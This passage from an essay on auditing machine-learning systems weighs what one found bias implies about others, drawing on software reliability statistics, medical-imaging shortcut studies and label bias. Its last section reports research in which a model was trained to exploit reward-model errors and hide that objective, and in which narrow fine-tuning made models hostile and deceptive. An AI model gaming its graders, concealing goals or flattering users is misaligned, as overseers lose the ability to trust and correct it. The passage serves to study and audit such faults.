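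| Moderately different (*a* = 2, *b* = 1) | 1.08 | 1.62 | 2.69 |
| Mostly clean, a few very bad (*a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.1) | 0.35 | 2.10 | 5.60 |

Someone who holds the last belief thinks that 62% of classifiers have no flaws, so finding one flaw puts this classifier among the 38% that have some.

A finding is also evidence that the audit works, as the other intuition held, but the calculation has so far ignored this by treating *p* as known. Suppose the auditor thinks her method is equally likely to detect 30% or 80% of flaws, and again uses *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. Before the audit, she expects to miss 0.90 flaws. That estimate falls to 0.78 after a clean audit and rises to 0.97 after one finding, 1.03 after two and 1.01 after three. Further findings hardly change it because they suggest both a worse classifier and a better audit. Measuring the detection rate on planted flaws beforehand removes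 this ambiguity.

### Software reliability models

Software engineers have tried to estimate the number of undiscovered faults since the early 1970s. In the model that Zygmunt Jelinski and Paul Moranda published in 1972, a program starts with a fixed number of faults, *N*, each of which adds the same amount φ to the rate at which the program fails. Every failure exposes one fault, which programmers repair at once and perfectly. The failure rate before the *i*-th failure is therefore

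rate = (*N* − *i* + 1)·φ

A program with ten faults that each cause 0.1 failures an hour at first fails once an hour, and its failure rate falls by 0.1 with each repair. Given the times between failures, a statistician can estimate *N*, the initial number of faults, and φ, the failure rate each fault adds. Subtracting the number of faults repaired from *N* gives the number remaining.

The later Goel-Okumoto model treats the total as a Poisson variable instead. If *A* is the expected total, the expected number of faults found by time *t* is *A*(1 − e^(−φ*t*)). When *A* and φ are known, the number found gives no information about the number remaining, so this model corresponds to the known rate and the earlier one to the fixed total. In practice, users estimate *A* and φ from the recorded failures, so those failures do affect the forecast of how many faults remain.

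In *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, Littlewood and Sofer tested the original Jelinski-Moranda model in the early 1980s on failure records that John Musa of Bell Labs had collected. At each failure, they used the record so far to predict the time until the next one, then compared the prediction with the actual time. The model was too optimistic on almost every data set. For one program, it estimated after every failure from the 25th to the 38th that no faults remained, yet the program kept failing. For another, it estimated an infinite number of faults throughout the first 150 failures.

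Littlewood and Sofer's Bayesian version gave better predictions on every data set they analysed, but it was usually still too optimistic. They blamed the assumption that all faults are the same size. If some faults cause failures much more often than others, programmers will tend to find those first, and early repairs will improve the program more than later ones. A straight line fitted to the early improvement then reaches zero too soon. As more data came in, the fitted line started lower and sloped less steeply, which they took as evidence that the true curve was flattening out. They thought their remarks also applied to Goel's work, but did not test it separately.

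Abdel Ghaly (1986) compared a larger set of reliability models on several real data sets and found that their accuracy varied too much to trust any one model on all data. He recommended checking a reliability model's past predictions on the program at hand before relying on its next one. An AI auditor can rarely do this, because it requires a long series of failures and repairs in the same system.

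### Whether faults cluster

If the bad-batch intuition is right, faults should cluster, and software engineers have counted faults in enough modules (the separate parts of a program) to test this. In *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system*, Hopkins and Hatton (2019) used about thirty years of defect records for a Fortran library of mathematical routines to examine how likely a routine was to have another defect, given the number already found in it. The second column below is calculated from their counts. The third shows the values expected if the same 645 defects were distributed among the routines at random.

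| Defects already found | Share with at least one more | Share if defects fell at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 26% |
| 1 | 25% | 14% |
| 2 | 41% | 10% |
| 3 | 47% | 7% |

The variance of the counts is about 2.2 times their mean, so they meet the condition under which finding a flaw is bad news. The paper describes 3,659 routines, but those in its table of defects add up to only 2,181. If the missing routines had no defects, the 20% would fall to 12%, and the other three observed shares would stay the same.

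Part of the clustering reflects length, since routines with three defects averaged 132 executable lines and those with none averaged 69. But length explained only a fifth of the variation in defects, and none of the other 16 measures of the code did much better. Hopkins and Hatton suspect that the clustering is essentially random. They had no data on how often people used each routine. People may have found a larger share of the defects in heavily used routines, so a high count could reflect a high detection rate rather than poor code.

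Telecommunications software shows similar clustering. Norman Fenton and Niclas Ohlsson reported in 2000 that 20% of modules contained about 60% of the faults found before release. Andersson and Runeson (2007), in *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems*, confirmed the pattern in three more projects. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, found it again in five releases of an Ericsson switching product, where the worst fifth of modules had 63% to 80% of the pre-release faults but only 23% to 32% of the code. Chance cannot explain this concentration, because the modules averaged at least 17 faults each, and if the faults were spread at random, the worst fifth would have little more than a quarter of them.

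For an auditor, it matters more whether modules with many known faults also have many unknown ones, and the studies disagree on this. In the two releases that Fenton and Ohlsson examined, 93% and 77% of the faults found before release were in modules that had none afterwards. The modules with the most faults in testing mostly had none after release. Both replications found the opposite. The corresponding shares were 13% to 36% in the first and 2% to 26% in the second, although the second counted only faults found in tests at customers' sites as post-release faults.

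Galinac Grbac and colleagues suggest that differences in testing effort could explain the conflict, but none of the three studies had data on effort. Under the Gamma-Poisson model, if testers examine every module equally hard, the modules with many findings probably have higher flaw rates and more faults left. But if testers examine some modules much harder than others, those modules will have more findings and fewer faults left. An auditor who compares two AI systems by their number of known biases has the same problem, because more people may have examined the system with the longer list.

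### Two auditors

If two auditors examine the same system separately, the overlap between their lists shows how much each of them misses. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the reasoning as a proportion. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two catches, *m* is the number in both and *N* is the whole population, then *n*₁/*N* ≈ *m*/*n*₂, and so

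*N* ≈ *n*₁ · *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose one auditor finds six flaws, another finds five, and three are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's flaws, which suggests that she finds about half of all flaws. If her five are about half, there are about ten in total. Together the auditors found eight different flaws, so about two remain unfound.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes because the numbers are so small. With only two flaws in common, the estimated total would be 15, with six unfound. With four in common, it would be 7.5, with half a flaw unfound. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates in software inspection.

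When the two lists don't overlap, the formula divides by zero. *Crowdtesting* (2018), which applies capture-recapture to bug reports from large groups of testers, uses *n*₁ + *n*₂ as the total in this case. That total implies that no bugs remain, but the lack of overlap suggests that many do.

Capture-recapture also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, and it undercounts when this is false. Suppose a classifier has ten flaws that a heatmap can show, such as reliance on a metal token, and ten that it cannot, such as reliance on compression traces. Two auditors using heatmaps might find six and five of the visible flaws, with three in common. They would again estimate a total of ten and conclude that two remain, when twelve do. The second auditor found half of the first one's flaws only because both were limited to flaws that heatmaps can show.

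The undercount persists if the hidden flaws are merely hard to find. If each auditor has a 60% chance of finding each of ten easy flaws and a 5% chance of finding each of ten hard ones, their lists will average 6.5 flaws each, with 3.6 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 12 instead of 20. But the formula overestimates the total if one auditor tests for hospital marks and the other for protected attributes, because their lists will barely overlap.

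Some versions of the method allow for differences between flaws or between testers. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) gives an example in which six batches of reports contained 12 bugs, seven of which appeared in only one batch. It estimates that there were 24 in total. The number of bugs that appeared only once suggests that others have not appeared at all. But even these versions work only if testers occasionally find the hidden flaws. Two auditors with different methods, such as heatmaps and recompressed images, would give a better estimate than two with the same method, provided that each could find some of the flaws the other finds.

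### The chance that the next test reveals something new

An auditor may not need the total. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats software testing like a survey of species and estimates the probability that the next test input will show a kind of behaviour nobody has seen yet. It uses the Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War. If *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in *n* tests, then

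probability that the next test shows a new kind ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 randomly chosen X-rays through a classifier and sorts its errors by apparent cause. If four causes each account for only one error, the chance that the next X-ray reveals a new cause is about 0.4%. Causes that have appeared many times do not affect the estimate.

The Good-Turing estimate is useful even when testing has found no errors. Testers can define the species more broadly, for example as the parts of a program that an input activates. The input that exposes the first error would also reveal a new species, so the chance of an error on the next input can be no higher than the chance of a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore uses the estimate as an upper bound on the chance of an error.

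*STADS* cites a proof that the estimator's mean squared error is below 1/*n*. For 1,000 tests, this bound allows a typical error of about three percentage points, several times the 0.4% in the example. But *STADS* reports that in practice the estimator comes close to the best available for any distribution.

Good-Turing also doesn't assume that all flaws are equally easy to find, since it doesn't count the rare ones. A 0.4% chance of something new could come from one unseen flaw or from hundreds of very rare ones. But the result applies only to inputs from the same source as the tests. We can learn little about Indiana's X-rays from an estimate based on Mount Sinai's, or about ordinary use from one based on an auditor's hand-picked cases.

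### Flaws that are hard to count

All the counting methods need a rule for what counts as one flaw, and there may be no natural rule for a trained network. The pneumonia study found that dozens of regions in an X-ray could each reveal the hospital. An auditor could record this as one flaw (the classifier can use the hospital as a shortcut) or as several, one for each region she confirmed the classifier relies on. In the Gamma-Poisson example with the weak audit, recording three flaws instead of one raises the expected number unfound from 1.62 to 2.69, although the classifier is the same. The Ericsson engineers filed one report for each place in the code that needed correcting, and the researchers removed duplicates, but a network's weights have no equivalent list of places.

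A count also treats every flaw as equally important. Littlewood and Sofer doubted that the number of remaining faults was worth estimating, and one of them had argued that reliability is the only measure of interest. Frequent failures are found first, so the remaining flaws may be rarer, but a rare failure can still be severe. A shortcut that affects one patient in ten thousand may matter more than a common one that changes only borderline scores. An auditor could extend the model by giving each flaw a severity, but she would then need evidence about how severe the unseen flaws are.

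Findings may not be independent. An auditor who discovers that a classifier uses the hospital tag will probably check scanner type and department next, and so find related flaws she would otherwise have missed. Three findings made this way are weaker evidence of a high flaw rate than three from separate searches. The formula also assumes that every finding is real, so an auditor should enter only findings she has confirmed by changing the feature.

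Auditors also often choose to examine systems they already suspect. The prior should then come from other suspected systems, which probably have more flaws on average. An audit should find more flaws in such a system, so a single finding is less surprising.

Auditors look for the kinds of flaw they expect, so the detection rate may be high for those and close to zero for everything else. Suppose that half of all flaws are of kinds the audit can detect, and that it finds 80% of these and none of the others. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the auditor initially expects one undetectable flaw. If a single underlying rate governs both kinds, that number falls to 0.71 after a clean audit and rises to 1.07 after one finding, while the expected number of remaining detectable flaws after one finding is only 0.21. If the undetectable flaws arise for unrelated reasons, their expected number stays at one whatever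 the audit finds. Counting detectable flaws can't show which assumption is correct. To judge that, an auditor needs to know what caused the flaw she found and whether the same cause could have produced flaws of a different kind.

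## Causes that produce several biases at once

In the Gamma-Poisson model, finding one flaw can suggest that there are more because classifiers differ in their flaw rates. They differ partly because a single decision by a developer can produce many flaws. Such decisions include which images to pool, what to use as the label, and how to train and test the model. An auditor who knows which decision produced a flaw can predict where others are likely to be.

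### How the data were collected

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams published neural networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a network of the same kind on similar data. Their X-rays without COVID-19 came from the NIH collection, which has 112,120 images from one hospital. Those with COVID-19 came from a public collection of 408 images, taken from figures in scientific papers and from the web. Because each diagnosis had its own source, any systematic difference between the two sources also separated the X-rays with COVID-19 from those without it.

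The network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain's Valencia region. The gap remained with simpler models. It also remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This second test addressed a possible difference in how the two datasets defined COVID-19, since published figures tend to show visible disease while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests.

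Heatmaps highlighted several spurious features in the same network: the markers that show the patient's left or right side, arrows added to the published figures, and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks to redraw negative X-rays as positive and positive ones as negative. These networks changed the opacity of the lungs, a genuine sign of disease, but they also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders.

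To test whether the network relied on side markers, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, roughly a millionfold increase in the odds, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. The team also moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, and the log odds rose by 6.57. Random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. These results come from individual images, so they show that the network can respond strongly to side markers and shoulder position, but not how much it relies on them on average.

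An auditor who had found only the side marker could have predicted the other shortcuts by asking how a hospital archive differs from a collection of journal figures. Comparing the sources would also have helped with the team's second dataset, which seemed much safer. Its positive and negative images came from the same region, but from different hospitals and dates. The 96,270 negative images came from one hospital in Valencia, and the 1,596 positive images came from several hospitals in the region. Networks trained on this dataset also did well on new images from it and badly on the first dataset.

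Developers can look for such differences before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each detect one kind of difference, such as image sharpness or contrast. If one of these classifiers can separate a collection's positive and negative images with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, the collection contains that shortcut. COVIDx, an open collection from the computer science community, had both a sharpness and a contrast shortcut, while three collections that medical professionals had curated had neither. One of the three was BIMCV, the source of the positive Spanish images in the study by DeGrave and colleagues. They combined those images with negatives from another collection, so checking BIMCV alone could not have revealed the differences between the two collections.

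Testing at another hospital will not expose every shortcut of this kind. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex about as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If COVID-19 is more common in the same sex at both, a network could use sex as a clue and still pass the external test. The researchers also found the difference in shoulder position in both datasets.

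### Which label stood in for the real target

Hospitals in the United States use commercial risk scores to select patients for programmes that offer extra help from nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used score on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its developer had trained it to predict medical costs as a proxy for health needs.

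The team tested whether Black and White patients with the same score *R* were equally healthy on average:

E[*H* | *R*, Black] = E[*H* | *R*, White]

Here *H* is a measure of health, and the equation did not hold. At the 97th percentile of risk, the threshold at which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. In a simulation, the team replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the difference disappeared, which raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

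Black and White patients with similar scores had roughly similar costs, though not similar health. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a model that predicted costs accurately would underestimate Black patients' needs. Comparing the model's predictions with actual costs could not have revealed this bias, nor could removing race from the inputs have fixed it.

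At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients, and higher cholesterol. An auditor who examined one measurement at a time could have reported these as five separate biases, but all five came from using spending as the label. That label probably produces other biases too. The likely reasons for the lower spending on Black patients include distance from care, poor transport and the demands of jobs or children, and patients of any race who face these obstacles are likely to receive scores that are too low.

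To check the cause, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted total cost, and 26.7% in the one that predicted active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. Because only the label differed, the choice of patients could not explain the difference between the models.

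### What training finds easy

A model does not have to use a shortcut in its training data. If the lungs alone are enough to diagnose pneumonia, a classifier could ignore the hospital tag. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines why ordinary training so often produces models that use the shortcut anyway. It studies tasks in which the real feature is simple to use and always gives the right answer, while the spurious feature is sometimes wrong.

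Suppose that most cows in the training pictures stand on grass and most camels on sand, with a few exceptions. A linear classifier has to separate the two animals by a fixed margin, and among the classifiers that do so, training tends towards the one with the smallest weights. In the image data that Nagarajan and colleagues examined, the weights had to grow as the number of pictures grew. A classifier that uses only shape must separate every picture by shape, which requires weights of total size ‖*w*_all‖. One that also uses the background needs shape mainly for the exceptions, for which a smaller size, ‖*w*_min‖, is enough. If *r* = ‖*w*_min‖ / ‖*w*_all‖, the weight on the background lies within these bounds:

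1 − 2√*r* ≤ weight on background ≤ 1/*r* − 1

If *r* is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8. Changing the background from grass to sand then lowers a cow's margin by at least 1.6, so the model classifies a cow that had the required margin of 1 as a camel. As the exceptions become more common, *r* approaches 1 and the upper bound approaches zero.

A model can also learn to rely on the background early in training and take very long to stop. At the start, every picture contributes about equally to the update, which changes the weight on the background in proportion to 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of pictures whose background agrees with the label. This factor is 0.9 when *p* is 0.95 and zero when *p* is 0.5. Later updates shrink as the model's errors shrink. Even when the widest-margin classifier would ignore the background, the background's influence relative to shape fades only about as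 fast as 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time.

To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a spurious feature that agreed with its label and one where the feature disagreed. They then duplicated the first kind until it outnumbered the second by ten to one. Duplication adds no new pictures and leaves the geometry unchanged, but networks trained on the duplicated set relied more on the spurious feature. This happened with handwritten digits and small colour photographs.

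If a classifier has learned one shortcut for these reasons, it has probably also learned others that were equally easy and agreed with the label about as often. The others may not resemble the first, and some are hard to guess by looking. In one of the team's experiments, most photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, regardless of the animal. Accuracy fell by roughly 20% or more when all the test photographs were green. The researchers traced this to a correlation between the label and a difference between two colour channels, which a person would not see.

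A feature's predictivity is how often it agrees with the label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it. Katherine Hermann and colleagues, who drew this distinction, argue that a network may rely on a highly available feature over a more predictive one. An auditor who ranks suspect features only by their correlation with the label can therefore miss the one the model uses.

Experiments in 2026 tried to express this preference as a number for each feature. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to sort texts in which two features always occurred together, such as Spanish computer code and English prose. They then tested it on English code and Spanish prose to see whether it had learned to recognise code or Spanish. From hundreds of such contests among 37 features, they gave each feature a strength *s*, much like a chess rating:

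preference for feature A over feature B ≈ *s*_A − *s*_B

The preference for learning one feature over another is measured in log odds. When the researchers left out one pair of features and calculated each feature's strength from the remaining pairs, they correctly predicted the preferred feature in the missing pair 92.4% of the time, or 96.5% for probes trained on the model's activations. The language of a text was among the strongest features, while lying and flattery were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies would therefore tend to learn almost any other feature that always accompanied the lies in its training data.

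These results are preliminary. AI systems did most of the programming, and the researchers did not review the code in detail. The strengths for fine-tuned models and for probes agreed only moderately. The ranking did not fully hold in a test with six features, and a collection of X-rays may contain dozens. When two features were about equally strong, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model learned.

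### Tests that cannot tell the models apart

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. A developer who retrains a model may therefore get one that relies on a different shortcut but has the same test score. If these models behave differently on other data, the developer can't tell from the test score which ones are better.

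One example is a forecast of an epidemic from its first few weeks. In a standard model, the disease spreads at rate β and each patient stays infectious for *D* days, so early infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/*D*. Only this difference can be estimated from early data. A spread rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days fits the first weeks as well as a rate of 0.7 with two days, because both give a difference of 0.2. But at the epidemic's peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the ten-day case and less than 5% in the two-day case.

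The same thing happened with real genetic data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models to predict pressure inside the eye from the genes of mostly British volunteers. Many genetic variants almost always occur together, so each model used a different representative from each cluster of variants. The models did about equally well on new British volunteers, but their performance varied much more on people of other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so the British test was almost useless for choosing a model that would work for people of other backgrounds.

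For neural networks, the team changed the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier this way, and the copies had almost the same accuracy, about 75.9%. The team repeated the procedure in medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. In every field, they found models with nearly equal test scores that differed on stress tests, evaluations designed to expose a particular weakness.

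Retraining can also help an auditor find the cause of a flaw. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failures, in which using the wrong feature improves a model's performance on the training data. In one skin-cancer dataset, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious lesions, so any model that made full use of the training data would use the ink. A flaw like this should appear in every retrained copy. If only some copies rely on the hospital tag, the data allowed a better solution, but the test didn't distinguish it from the flawed one.

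Underspecification makes a bias found in one copy of a model less informative about the other copies. For the same reason, retraining a flawed copy may replace its known shortcut with an unknown one.

### Where each cause points

| Cause | Further flaws to expect | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Data from sources with different rates of the outcome | Reliance on anything else that differs between the sources, such as markers, positioning or type of scanner | Train a classifier to recognise the source, then equalise the rates and retrain |
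| A label that measures the target unequally across groups | The same bias in other measures of the target, and biases against other groups that the label undercounts | Compare scores with several direct measures of the target, then retrain on another label |
| Training that favours easy features | Reliance on unrelated features that are easy to extract and usually agree with the label | Test the rare examples in which each feature disagrees with the label |
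| A test that gives good and bad models the same score | Different flaws in different copies, including flaws that the developer's test cannot detect | Retrain with several random seeds and compare the copies on stress tests |

Several causes can contribute to one flaw. The way researchers collected the data gave the COVID-19 networks a clue that perfectly predicted the diagnosis in that data, and an internal test could not distinguish a network that used this clue from one that recognised the disease. The auditor should follow up each cause she can confirm.

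### How common flaws are

How much a finding adds also depends on how common flaws are in models of the same kind. In COVID-19 imaging, they seem to have been very common. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models, and names shortcut learning as a major reason. The review doesn't measure how common shortcuts were, since a model can be unfit for clinical use for other reasons. But DeGrave and colleagues cite six papers whose models were trained on data with one source for each diagnosis, which gave all six models the same opportunity to learn shortcuts.

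Outside medicine, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have collected reports of data leakage from many scientific fields. Leakage occurs when a model's training data contain information it should not have, such as copies of test examples, which makes its test score too high. Their list shows that the problem is widespread, but calculating a base rate would also require knowing how many papers the reviewers checked and how they chose them.

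When other serious flaws are already common, finding one bias raises their probability less. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reliance on a hospital tag is three times as common among classifiers with other serious flaws as among those without. If 20% of classifiers have other serious flaws, finding that a classifier relies on the tag raises the probability that it has them from 20% to 43%. If 90% have them, the probability rises only from 90% to 96%. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but in the second the auditor already had good reason to distrust the classifier.

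A small update should therefore give a developer little comfort. An auditor examining a COVID-19 classifier in 2020 should have expected shortcuts before seeing a heatmap. Finding one would still have been useful because it could have shown her what caused it, and therefore which tests to run next.

### Extent of condition and extent of cause

When a nuclear plant investigates a significant problem, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects it to determine both the extent of condition (where else the same fault exists) and the extent of cause (what else the underlying cause has affected). If a valve failed because of a worn seal, engineers determine the extent of condition by checking the seals on similar valves. If the seal wore out because the maintenance schedule was wrong, they determine the extent of cause by checking pumps and other equipment on that schedule, even if none of it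 contains a seal.

In the X-ray example, the auditor has confirmed that a classifier relies on a hospital tag. To find the extent of condition, she would look for the same shortcut in other forms. She could test the other hospital's tag, tags in other corners and images from portable machines. Since Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an image could reveal the hospital, she should also test the classifier with the tag painted out. She should also check other classifiers that the developer trained on the same images.

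The tag helped the classifier predict pneumonia because the developer had pooled two hospitals with very different rates of the disease, and this pooling could cause other biases too. The auditor should therefore list what else differs between the hospitals, such as the scanners, the positioning of patients, their ages and the share who were already inpatients, and test whether the classifier relies on each. If the classifier also detects other diseases, she should compare their rates at the two hospitals, because any disease with unequal rates could have its own shortcut. She can then retrain on balanced cohorts, as Zech and colleagues did, to see how much of the problem comes from the unequal rates.

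She would also ask why the developer's test missed the tag. If the developer had split the pooled images at random into training and test sets, she would have the same reason to suspect every other model the developer tested this way, including models for other diseases and other kinds of scan. She would miss those models if she checked only for more tags.

### When the cause is isolated

Sometimes the cause of a bias is an isolated error. Suppose a classifier relies on a date stamp, and an auditor traces it to a wrong setting on one scanner, which printed the date on 200 images during a week when most of its patients had pneumonia. The developer removes those images and retrains the classifier. It no longer responds to the stamp, and its other behaviour stays the same. The auditor can infer very little from the scanner error about whether the classifier also relies on sex, positioning or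 the choice of hospital.

Similarly, the one unplanted fault that Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed in AuditBench came from a single mistake in the training data and was not a sign of many other faults.

The date stamp shows that the developer's test could miss a shortcut. But this hardly distinguishes the classifier from others, because most developers split their data at random, and most tests on data split that way would have missed the date stamp too.

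A developer has an interest in calling a flaw isolated, so the auditor should ask for the result of retraining without the 200 images before she accepts that claim. She should also ask for copies trained with several random seeds, because a single retrained copy might have stopped responding to the date stamp by chance. If some copies still respond to it, the stamp or something like it must occur elsewhere in the data, and the search for the flaw's cause has to continue.

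## Whether a bias in a language model signals other misbehaviour

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications, and an auditor finds that it scores the same application lower when the applicant mentions a disability. The model could have acquired this bias at either of two stages of training. In pretraining, it learned to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and it may have absorbed the prejudices of the people who wrote that text. Later, developers rewarded the kinds of answer they wanted, and the bias may be a symptom of something they rewarded, intentionally or not. If the bias came from pretraining, the auditor has learned something about the text, but if it came from the rewards, she has learned something about a process that also shaped the rest of the model's behaviour.

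Comparing the finished model with its pretrained version gives some evidence of whether a bias came from pretraining or later training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) makes this comparison for hiring. The researchers used public labour-market data to generate candidate profiles with measurable qualifications and stated demographic attributes, then worked out how much weight each model gave to each factor. The models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. Training after pretraining had shifted the models' internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired, and had shifted gender and race in the opposite direction. A bias against disabled applicants can therefore come partly from training that developers meant as an improvement. The later training may only have taught the models more associations, so this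 result doesn't show that they had learned to put pleasing their graders above everything else.

### A model that exploits its graders

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a model whose flaws all had one known cause. Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second network, the reward model, imitates human judgement to score the chatbot's answers. The chatbot learns to give answers that score well, including any that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly.

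The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, which they called reward-model biases. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even omelette recipes. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on machine-written documents that presented all 52 as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and kept the other five for testing. The model also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except the claim that reward models scored them highly, so Anthropic concluded that the model had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

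At first the model readily admitted this objective, so the researchers also trained it to hide the objective. They then gave the model to four teams who knew nothing about its training. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its root cause. They also had to list everything else the model did for the same reason, which is the extent-of-cause question that nuclear inspectors ask about a failed valve.

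Three of the four teams answered correctly. All three had a sample of the training data and found the few documents in it that described the reward-model errors. They could then read the full list or prompt the model about such errors. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed.

The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviours and looked through the sparse features that became active, one of which led it to the documents. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar to that sentence worked just as well. Searching with the chocolate omelette recipe instead found only other recipes. However, the sparse features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model errors, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

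The teams also gathered evidence by talking to the model, which rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or tell them what they want to hear. When auditors wrote the opening of a supposedly private note for the model to continue, it sometimes added a reminder not to mention reward models. The model also concealed less when it had to write the user's side of a conversation as well as its own.

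This study is the clearest case of one odd behaviour leading auditors to many others, but Anthropic built the connection deliberately. The documents given to the model described the five held-out errors, though training had never rewarded it for exploiting them. The study therefore shows that a single learned objective can link unrelated flaws, but not how often ordinary training produces such an objective. Real training data may also lack a small set of documents that explains all of a model's flaws, and four teams are too few to estimate a success rate reliably.

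### Emergent misalignment

Misbehaviour can also spread without documents that connect the cases. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. On questions unrelated to programming, the model then expressed hostility to humans, gave malicious life advice and acted deceptively. The team called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

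*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each field, the researchers generated 6,000 questions and three kinds of answer: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. The wrong answers in every field caused similar levels of misalignment, more than the insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

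*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also replicated this result, but with multiple-choice questions in which one option is plainly misaligned. To check the questions, the researchers gave them to GPT-5.2. It chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time as an ordinary assistant and 99% of the time when told to pick what a misaligned AI would choose. After the narrow harmful training, models chose misaligned options substantially more often.

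While these experiments began with bad code or bad advice, Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, began with racial bias. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small model that accepts images, on 1,500 examples from a dataset that pairs photographs of faces with racist answers to questions about them. They then asked it questions about 250 ordinary images and gave it 150 text questions on general subjects. Another AI model rated each answer's misalignment from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question.

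The average score on ordinary images rose from 1.4 before fine-tuning to 70.7 afterwards, and the score on text questions reached 41.2. When fine-tuning could change far fewer parameters, the score was still 39.1 on images but only 1.2 on text. An auditor who tested that version with text alone would have missed nearly all the damage. The paper also reports 39.12, with the same margin of error, for a different experiment in which only 10% of the training answers were harmful, so one of the two figures may be a copying mistake.

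This is the most direct evidence that training on demographic bias can affect a model's answers elsewhere. But some of the bad answers about ordinary images were stereotyped, so part of the score may reflect the same racism applied to new images. Gulati and Raval trained the model on racist answers deliberately and intensively, which is very different from finding a modest hiring bias in a commercial product.

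Conversely, a bias can appear as a side effect of training on harmless material. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was acceptable in its own setting, but models carried the behaviour into settings where it was not. Depending on the model, the failure rate on gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. In a separate experiment on privacy, the failure rate rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. An auditor who traced a gender bias to such training would have reason to look for other settings where the same behaviour does harm, but no particular reason to suspect malice.

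### How broad the misalignment is

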